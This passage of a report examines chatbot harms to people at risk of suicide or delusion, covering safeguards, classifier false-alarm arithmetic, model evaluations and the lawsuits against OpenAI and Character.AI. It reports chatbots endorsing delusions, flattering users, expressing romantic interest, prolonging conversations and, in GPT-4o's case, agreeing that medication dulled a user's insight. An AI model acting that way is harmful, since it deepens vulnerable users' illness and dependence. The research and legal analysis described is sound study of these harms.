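The uplift estimates above describe the risk before safeguards, but further work can reduce only the risk that remains after them. In Williams and colleagues' study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

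That leaves only 0.1 percentage points above the baseline. The remaining expected harm is 100 deaths a year at the minimum toll, or about 1,400 at an average toll of 1.4 million, and more work on the same safeguards would remove only part of it. Even a 1% effect on suicide is large enough to compete with that for priority, especially once we add the psychosis, hospital admissions and broken families that neither estimate counts.

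The two harms also differ in timing. At an added risk of 1.2% a year, there is an 89% chance of no extra epidemic in a decade. If the 1% effect on suicide is real and harmful, it would cause more than 7,000 deaths over the same period.

This case depends heavily on the safeguards against uplift being in place and working. One of the two measures is a legal requirement that no AI company can impose by itself. The protection also fails if an attacker can use an equally capable model that lacks it, so further work on one company's weapons filter may prevent little harm. But a company that improves its replies to people in distress will help them whatever its rivals do, because most of them are not looking for a worse chatbot.

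## How safeguards for vulnerable users work, and how well

Some safeguards change how a chatbot replies to everyone. Others try to identify users in danger and treat them differently. The second kind is harder, because a company looking for a rare problem among hundreds of millions of people will mostly flag people who don't have it.

### Writing better replies

OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT began with written guides, which the company calls taxonomies. These describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and what makes a reply good or bad. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides and wrote ideal replies. The company then used this material to train the model and measured how often its replies complied. OpenAI says more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped in some way.

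The guides are necessary because common sense doesn't settle what to write to someone who is deluded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. In the reply OpenAI wants, the chatbot takes the fear seriously but states clearly that no outside force can do this. It doesn't argue about what the user saw in the sky. It suggests calming exercises and asks whether the user feels able to talk to a friend, a doctor or a mental health professional.

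In another example, a user writes that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot replies that it can add to what people offer but shouldn't replace them, and asks why talking to it feels easier. The question may help the user think about the problem, but it also keeps them talking to the chatbot. The reply about the aircraft also ends by inviting the user to continue. Such an invitation may be right for someone who is terrified and alone at three in the morning, but wrong for someone who has been typing for ten hours.

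Training changes one model at a time, and ChatGPT has offered its users several, so OpenAI also switches sensitive conversations that begin with another model to a safer model. The safer model then has to continue a conversation that may already contain the first model's mistakes. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages were the strongest influence on whether it endorsed a delusion, so a model that does well in a fresh conversation could do worse when taking over from another model.

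Crisis referrals, such as a suicide helpline number, are easy to provide and count, but the count is a poor measure of help. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. Someone who has ignored a helpline number for months learns nothing from seeing it again, and may think the chatbot wants to end the conversation.

ChatGPT also shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. These don't require the company to detect anything, and a user who doesn't need one can dismiss it with one click. They probably work least well for the people who need them most, since a person in a manic episode who feels no need for sleep is unlikely to stop because of a pop-up.

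### Safeguards that depend on age

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can then set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and OpenAI may alert them if it finds signs of acute distress. The parent and the teenager both have to agree to the link, so these controls don't help teenagers whose parents don't know what they use chatbots for.

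Age prediction works without a parent's involvement. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced that ChatGPT would begin estimating whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The estimate draws on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is used, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. On flagged accounts, ChatGPT blocks graphic violence, sexual roleplay, depictions of self-harm and content about extreme beauty standards, among other things.

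In August OpenAI created a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections and more parental controls. The company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts* reports that an adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. Adults who want that access back therefore have to give a photo of their face to a company they may never have heard of. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sort its users by age. It planned to let adults see some of the content it blocks for teenagers, and The Decoder describes age checks as a necessary first step.

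Character.AI took the most drastic measure, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. It made the change the following month. The ban removes the product that caused concern, and nobody has to judge whether a particular teenager is in distress. It also takes the product away from teenagers who enjoyed it harmlessly or found it comforting. The ban's effect on teenagers' safety depends on where they went instead. A teenager who moved to a football forum is probably safer, but one who moved to an app with no age check may not be.

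Age-based safeguards are easier to justify than most others, because people widely accept that children need more protection. But they can't be the main answer to delusions, because only 13 of the 185 people in the King's College London reports were under 18.

### Why a weapons filter is a poor model

Companies had already built filters for dangerous biology when these cases appeared. Suicide and delusion differ from that problem in almost every way that affects the design of safeguards, so treating them as two more forbidden topics is a poor fit.

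| | Weapons filter | Safeguard for vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Narrow, and few people ask about it | Common: grief, loneliness, sleep, faith, medication |
| User | Hides their purpose and tries again after a refusal | Usually isn't trying to get past anything |
| Right response | Refuse | Stay in the conversation, but reply differently |
| Where the danger lies | Often in a single answer | Often in hundreds of replies |
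| Cost of a mistaken refusal | A biologist has to look elsewhere | A person in distress may feel rejected |

The contrast isn't perfect. A careful attacker may spread questions over many conversations, and a chatbot should refuse to give a suicidal person information about methods. But that refusal is only a small part of a good reply, because the person is still in the conversation and still in danger.

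A chatbot can also learn to refuse the riskiest questions without learning to judge risk. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes a test of older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers asked each chatbot 30 questions about suicide, sorted into five levels of risk, 100 times. None of the chatbots ever directly answered a very high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk ones. Between these extremes, where most distressed people's questions probably fall, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish one level of risk from another.

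A filter that checks one reply at a time can also miss danger because, as *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out, every reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows someone losing touch with reality. Telling a user once that their idea is interesting does no damage, but it may do a great deal if the chatbot has said so every night for two months and the user now believes the idea is a mission from God.

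One alternative is to keep a running score for the whole conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that making a chatbot's replies depend on a score of how delusional the user's language had become substantially weakened the escalation. But such a score is a classifier, so its usefulness depends on how many mistakes it makes.

### One correct flag in eight

Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are at risk, which is the share that OpenAI found showing explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A classifier that catches 95% of them finds 1,425 and misses 75. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, that adds 9,985 people who are not at risk. The share of flags that are correct is

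$$\frac{r\,s}{r\,s + (1-r)\,f} = \frac{1{,}425}{1{,}425 + 9{,}985} \approx 12.5\%$$

where $r$ is the share of users at risk, $s$ is the share of those whom the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. About one flag in eight is right.

Catching more of the people at risk would hardly change this. Even if the classifier caught all 1,500, only 13% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false flags would help more, but for half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 700 of the users who are not at risk. That would be difficult because many of these users also write about death.

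Human reviewers could sort the correct flags from the false ones, but there would be too many flags to review. With 800 million weekly users, the classifier would flag about 9.1 million people a week. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 38,000 full-time reviewers.

A second classifier could check the first one's flags. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and only 10% of the false ones, 56% of the remaining flags would be correct, and the number of reviewers would fall to about 7,600. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because both could easily flag a realistic suicide scene in a novel by mistake.

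How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag.

| What a flag triggers | What it costs someone who was fine |
|---|---|
| A more careful reply | An answer that seems a little stiff |
| A helpline number | Irritation, or a feeling of being dismissed |
| A restricted account | Lost features, and perhaps a selfie to get them back |
| Human review | A stranger reads their private messages |
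| An alert to a parent or the police | Lost trust, and sometimes real danger |

One correct flag in eight is good enough for the first two rows, because showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it does little harm and is worth it to reach one who does. For the last row, it would mean seven mistaken police visits for every justified one. Alerting parents can also be dangerous, for example when a teenager has been writing about a parent's violence.

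The damage to trust extends beyond the people whom the classifier flags. Anyone who hears that a chatbot may alert the police could decide never to mention suicide to it. Some of them will have nobody else to tell, and their silence will make the classifier miss more of the people it was built to find.

Predicting age is easier because minors are much more common than people planning suicide. Suppose a tenth of accounts belong to minors, and the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Out of a million accounts, it would correctly flag 80,000 and wrongly flag 45,000, so nearly two in three flags would be correct, even though this classifier is worse than the one in the suicide example. The other 20,000 minors would still get the adult product.

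### OpenAI's results from October 2025

OpenAI tested its October 2025 update to GPT-5 with an automated grader, which scored the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Clinicians also compared the new version's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

| Area | Compliant replies, August version | Compliant replies, October version | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
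|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and other serious symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI has since replaced the models tested, but these results are still a good example of how a company can report progress in this area. OpenAI wrote the tests with help from clinicians in a network it had set up, and "compliant" means that a reply matched the company's own guides. The percentages therefore show that the training worked as intended, but any claim that users were safer depends on how good those guides are.

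By the automated grader's scores, failures in the psychosis and mania test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, whereas the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the automated scores compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. Still, a company that trains and grades a model with the same guides should expect inflated scores.

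The clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician approved of half the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and the kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. That is close to the kappa for the King's College London raters who judged whether people were deluded. With this much disagreement among experts, the difference between scores of 92% and 97% doesn't mean much.

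OpenAI chose test conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad reply. The company also reported that its models stayed above 95% reliability in a new set of long, difficult conversations. It had earlier admitted that its safeguards could weaken in such conversations.

In December, however, eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reported that psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK had investigated the free version of ChatGPT and found that it still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice.

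### Independent tests with single messages

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues provide a baseline from shortly before OpenAI's update. They wrote 79 messages containing signs of psychosis, such as paranoia, grandiosity or disorganised speech, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they entered each message once into each of three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

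In the main analysis, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times higher for psychotic messages than for ordinary ones in the free version, and about 9 times higher in the paid version of GPT-5. When the researchers analysed each version separately, the odds were 43 times higher for the free version, 14 times for GPT-4o and 9 times for the paid GPT-5. The confidence intervals are wide, and the true figure for the free version in the main analysis could plausibly be from 12 to 54.

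The headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, as does the researchers' own summary. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were less than appropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would imply about 58% for psychotic messages. That would still be a terrible result, but it is less than 12 times the rate for ordinary messages.

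Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and the paid GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as safer. The free version was clearly worse than the paid one. That gap matters because people at risk of psychosis are more likely than others to be poor, and the great majority of ChatGPT's users don't pay. In an exploratory analysis, ChatGPT also did worse with grandiose or disorganised messages than with delusional ones, possibly because a grandiose message can read like ordinary enthusiasm about a new project.

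OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study appeared, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). Repeating the test with the same messages would show whether the newer versions improved, but only if nobody had trained them on those messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* calls this problem an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Testing single messages also can't show how a chatbot behaves after weeks of conversation, and Jutla thinks this limitation may have made ChatGPT look better than it is.

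### Independent tests with long conversations

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) studies longer conversations using a fictional man called Lee, who is depressed, withdrawn and increasingly convinced that reality is a computer simulation. One of the researchers played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier version of GPT-5, which went along with the delusion. In December 2025, the researchers gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, and then sent a test message. In one of these messages, Lee proposes to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another he asks for help cutting off his family.

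Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and on four kinds of safe behaviour, such as offering other explanations or suggesting outside help. The raters didn't know which model had written each reply.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
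| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The first three models did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the last two, but the gap between the groups was very large. GPT-4o's average risk rose with a longer history, from 0.77 with none to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with the full conversation. Grok was already so risky in its first reply that it had less room to get worse. Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew, apparently because the longer conversation contained more evidence that Lee was ill.

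When Lee considered stopping his medication, GPT-4o advised him to consult the person who had prescribed it. But it also agreed that the pills were dulling his view of the simulation, and offered to help him record what he noticed without them. GPT-5.2, by contrast, was asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, it declined to present the simulation as fact, and offered to write that his thoughts had become overwhelming and that he couldn't go on dealing with them alone.

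This is encouraging for routing, because each model received the earlier messages as if it had written them itself, much as a safer model would after a handover. The safer models often used the existing relationship to help Lee, and took responsibility for the earlier mistakes so that he wouldn't feel betrayed by the change of tone. Nicholls told 404 Media that the results are evidence that safer behaviour is technically feasible, so it is reasonable to expect it from every developer.

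The study covers only one fictional person with one main delusion, and Nicholls and colleagues collected a single reply to most of the test messages. Real users are more varied. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, uses 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm. Most stretches are up to 20 messages long. At each of the user's messages, the researchers had a different model write the next reply, and a judge model, GPT-5.1, checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours. These are some of the results, as percentages of the replies tested:

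| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

Each column covers stretches of conversation that the researchers chose because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour in them. This explains much of the difference between the first two rows. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and almost any second attempt would show less of a behaviour than replies selected for showing it. The researchers add that the original conversations may have involved memory and other product features missing from their test, so the test could understate how often real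 users encounter these behaviours.

A chatbot can score low for harmful behaviour and still fail to help someone in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, seldom endorsed delusions or expressed romantic interest, but it almost never discouraged self-harm.

Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on delusions and relationships, but GPT-5.4 was far better than all three. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. A larger Qwen model often justified harmful replies in its reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay.

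The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of long conversations. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies when it had only the selected stretch of conversation, but in 41.1% when it also had the 350 messages before that stretch. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-5.2 became safer with more history. The difference may come from what the histories contain. Lee's delusion grows steadily until any careful reader would be alarmed, whereas hundreds of real messages may include recipes, work problems and jokes that make the user seem fine. If so, a longer history makes a good model safer when it contains clear evidence of illness, but less safe when the evidence is scattered.

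Both teams accessed the models through a programming interface, without the routing, break reminders and age checks that consumer products add. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of access with the chat windows people use, because researchers almost never test those windows. Until more researchers do, evidence about how models reply will be much better than evidence about whether the other safeguards work.

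### Catching a bad turn early

The largest of these tests, reported in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), looked at which users were at most risk and whether a small correction could help them. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five conditions, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model rated each reply on a scale from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10.

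Replies were rated most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and least concerning when the user had obsessive-compulsive disorder. A simulated healthy adult with the same six aims got much safer replies. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, and did so fastest with psychosis and mania. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except Grok.

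The University of Oxford points out that the results don't show how often bad replies occur in ordinary use, because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to provoke them. The results also depend on a model's judgement, which the team checked by having 27 clinicians rate 488 exchanges. The clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the model's and only 0.41 with one another's, so the model was about as reliable as another clinician.

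The choice of judge may also affect which company comes first. In this study Anthropic's models played the users and rated the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. In *DelusionEval* an OpenAI model was the judge, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best on most measures. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Claude with GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude's average rose to 1.9, still lower than any other model's original score. They conclude that favouritism can't explain Claude's lead, but this would be more convincing if they had also retested the other models with the new judge. Blinded human raters in the study of Lee found no significant difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 and put both far ahead of Grok and Gemini, and that broad division is more trustworthy than any exact ranking.

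Weilnhammer and colleagues then took the first reply in each conversation that had scored 7 or more and replaced it with a calmer version. This made the chatbot's later replies less concerning, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. The difference was not large; the reported coefficient is −0.41, which is small if it refers to points on the ten-point scale. Replacing the user's previous message had a much clearer effect on the next reply, but companies cannot rewrite users' messages.

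Even so, the result suggests a practical safeguard. A classifier could check every reply in the context of the whole conversation, and the system could rewrite a bad one before the user sees it. Because the problems are rare, many alarms would be false, but a false alarm would only give the user a slightly different answer. Nobody would have to read their messages or call their parents. The researchers warn that reducing one risk may increase another. For example, a chatbot that shows more empathy might give less help with dangerous plans but make a lonely user more dependent on it.

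## What the lawsuits and new laws demand

Companies adopted most of these safeguards by choice. Families and state governments are now asking courts to require them, or at least to make companies pay for leaving them out, and a few legislatures have passed laws requiring some of them. No jury appears to have decided a case about a chatbot's part in a suicide or a delusion, so the complaints show what plaintiffs think the law should require, and only a few rulings give any indication of whether judges agree.

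### What a family has to prove

Most of the suits treat the chatbot as a defective product. In a design defect claim, a family argues that the product was dangerous even when it worked as its makers intended. California juries use two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, they ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, if the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

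According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate argues in its complaint that no reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to confirm somebody's paranoid beliefs. That is surely true of most consumers. The risk-benefit test gives a company more room to defend itself, because jurors also consider whether a safer design was feasible and what users would have lost by it. In tests by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-5.2 handled a deluded user far better than GPT-4o, so a safer design is possible now. But GPT-5.2 came out after Soelberg died, so a jury would have to decide what OpenAI could have built before then.

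In a petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lawyers for several families list the ChatGPT features they consider defective: its memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its sycophancy, its tendency to prolong conversations and its availability at all hours. A jury could easily accept some of these objections and reject others. Few users would miss flattery that feeds a delusion, but someone with nobody to call at night may value a chatbot mainly for being available.

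Design defect claims usually rest on strict liability, so the family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability compensates people for visible harm but may discourage AI systems whose larger benefits are hard to see. The evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness and depression gives his argument some support. But the argument works better against making companies pay for every harm than against the risk-benefit test, because that test lets a company present those benefits to the jury.

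A negligence claim does require carelessness. The family must show that the company left out a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. A well-known formula, from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, treats the omission as negligent if

$$B < pL$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $p$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard would cost $20 million a year and prevent five deaths, and a court values each death at $10 million. The expected loss is $50 million, so leaving the safeguard out would be negligent.

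Juries don't calculate $pL$, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and nobody knows how many deaths a given safeguard prevents. But $pL$ is a form of expected harm, and it gives five deaths in five cities the same weight as five in one place. Negligence law has no equivalent of SB 53's single-incident threshold.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the company knew or should have known about and that ordinary users wouldn't recognise. Warnings are easy to add and may help. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, a user who knew that the chatbot might be flattering her was much less likely to spiral into false beliefs. But a man who already believes that his family is plotting against him may think the warning is part of the plot.

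A wrongful death claim lets relatives sue for what they lost, provided they can prove one of the other claims. A related claim, the survival action, lets the estate sue for whatever the dead person could have sued for.

Deception claims are about what a company told its customers, for example that a product was safe for teenagers. A state attorney general can win one without proving that a chatbot caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. But a company could protect itself from these claims by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

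### How the companies defend themselves

The dispute over causation in the Raine case is likely to recur in almost every suit about a death. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so an earlier wrong does not count as the legal cause of the death. They make exceptions, for instance when the wrong itself produced the suicidal impulse, and the families will have to show that one applies.

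OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use has several problems as a legal defence. Minors can usually cancel contracts, and people who never used the product, such as Suzanne Adams, never agreed to those terms. Misuse also tends to defeat a product liability claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it. OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of Raine's messages, so the company would struggle to argue that his use of ChatGPT was unforeseeable.

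The free speech defence is more serious. Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, like a novel or a song, and that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive them. In the 1980s and 1990s, American courts rejected suits by families who blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Judges feared that artists would avoid dark subjects if they had to pay whenever a listener or player came to harm.

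But a songwriter doesn't know who is listening, whereas a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just described a plan to die. Speech between two people can lose its protection in those circumstances. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for urging her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. The analogy isn't exact, since Carter knew what she was doing and wanted him to die, but the ruling shows that suicide cases need not all follow the one about the song.

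How far the defence applies also depends on the remedy. An order that forbids a chatbot to discuss Stoic ideas about death would restrict what people can read much more than an order to check users' ages or limit what the chatbot remembers.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In a Los Angeles case about social media, Meta, Snap, ByteDance and Google cited it in trying to exclude most of the families' expert testimony. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused, ruling that experts may testify about the platforms' design, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports.

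Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to this protection than social media companies, because their own model writes the reply. A sentence that nobody had written before is hard to attribute to someone else, though the companies could argue that the model only recombines other people's writing or that the user's prompt produced the reply. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a court to dismiss the Setzer case, but OpenAI has raised it in the Raine family's lawsuit.

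Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has also barred companies that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her lawyers describe it as the country's first wrongful death suit of this kind against an AI company. Google was a defendant because of its history with the founders. Both had worked on chatbots at Google and left in 2021 after the company refused to release one they had built (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal that also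 gave it a licence to some of Character.AI's technology.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words generated by a language model should count. She did let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed the product claims where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations.

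Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbots, though some accounts of the ruling made it sound as though they had lost that protection. Another judge could rule differently. An appeal might have produced an answer that bound other courts, but the case ended first.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and others by families in Colorado, Texas and New York. According to Nolan, the court filings contain no admission of liability, and the companies have not disclosed the terms. JURIST reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause for reopening the case.

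A settlement spares a family years of litigation, but it is weak evidence of fault because companies also settle cases they might have won. When the terms are secret, other developers can't tell how much the companies paid, so they can't easily compare the cost of a lawsuit with the cost of a safeguard.

### The ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. That October they amended their complaint to allege that, in the year before he died, the company deliberately relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide. If proven, this would be considerably worse than carelessness.

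Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November. Batt and Dinçer (2025) describe them in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*. Both writers work for the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the cases. Four suits concern people who died, and in the other three the plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves.

Judge Stephen Murphy's coordination order of 3 February 2026 covers twelve cases, one fewer than the Daily Journal had reported after the hearing. He left out another suit because he had seen no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice. Under coordination, one judge manages the evidence and the shared legal questions, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative, unlike in a class action.

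OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father and the bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Coordination delayed their cases, since Murphy paused all twelve until a new judge could take over. The other families' lawyers argued that the cases involve the same product, and even the same version of it, so separate courts would repeat work and might contradict one another. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California's Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, has since ordered the coordination, officially named Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431).

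Tech Justice Law expects three more suits to join the group, one by Mathias Habib's family and the others by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Besides negligence and product liability, these suits allege manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. Deliberate encouragement will be hard to prove against a company whose chatbot also gives out helpline numbers.

The deaths in Greenwich, Connecticut, led to two suits. The Adams estate is suing in state court over Soelberg's killing of his mother, and the Soelberg estate is suing in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's suit under a doctrine that lets federal courts defer to similar state proceedings in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026.

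Seeborg reasoned that a failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew about, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI may have known that ChatGPT could push a deluded user towards suicide without knowing that it could push him towards violence against his mother, or the reverse. The same messages could therefore make the company liable for one death but not the other. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused either death.

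The speech defence has come up again in Florida, where OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. A ruling on that point would help show whether Conway's caution about chatbot speech was unusual.

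Plaintiffs are still filing new complaints. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes one from November 2026, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him.

The closest thing to a jury verdict on chatbot harms comes from a social media case, in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge has refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The verdict is encouraging for the families because it shows that jurors will blame a product's design for psychological harm. But the woman could testify about her own experience, which is impossible for the victim in a suit over a suicide.

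### State governments as plaintiffs

Attorneys general began by sending letters to companies. In August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 warned twelve companies about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), from the same office, describes a December letter demanding better safeguards for vulnerable users in general.

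On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* adds that state prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation a month earlier, after reading the chat logs of the man accused of the Florida State University shooting.

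PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what a court counts as a violation. For example, the maximum would be $500,000 if the court counted 50 misleading statements, but $1 billion if it counted 100,000 misled customers.

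On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts this with the 2023 litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined.

The Meta cases gave the states a model for suing OpenAI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts Meta's settlement over children's safety at $18 billion. Another article says the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, though that figure may refer to a different case.

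The eight states' main charge is deception. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states argue that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds and misled parents in particular. Their examples include the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, and a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which they say it broke. The states also present sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent.

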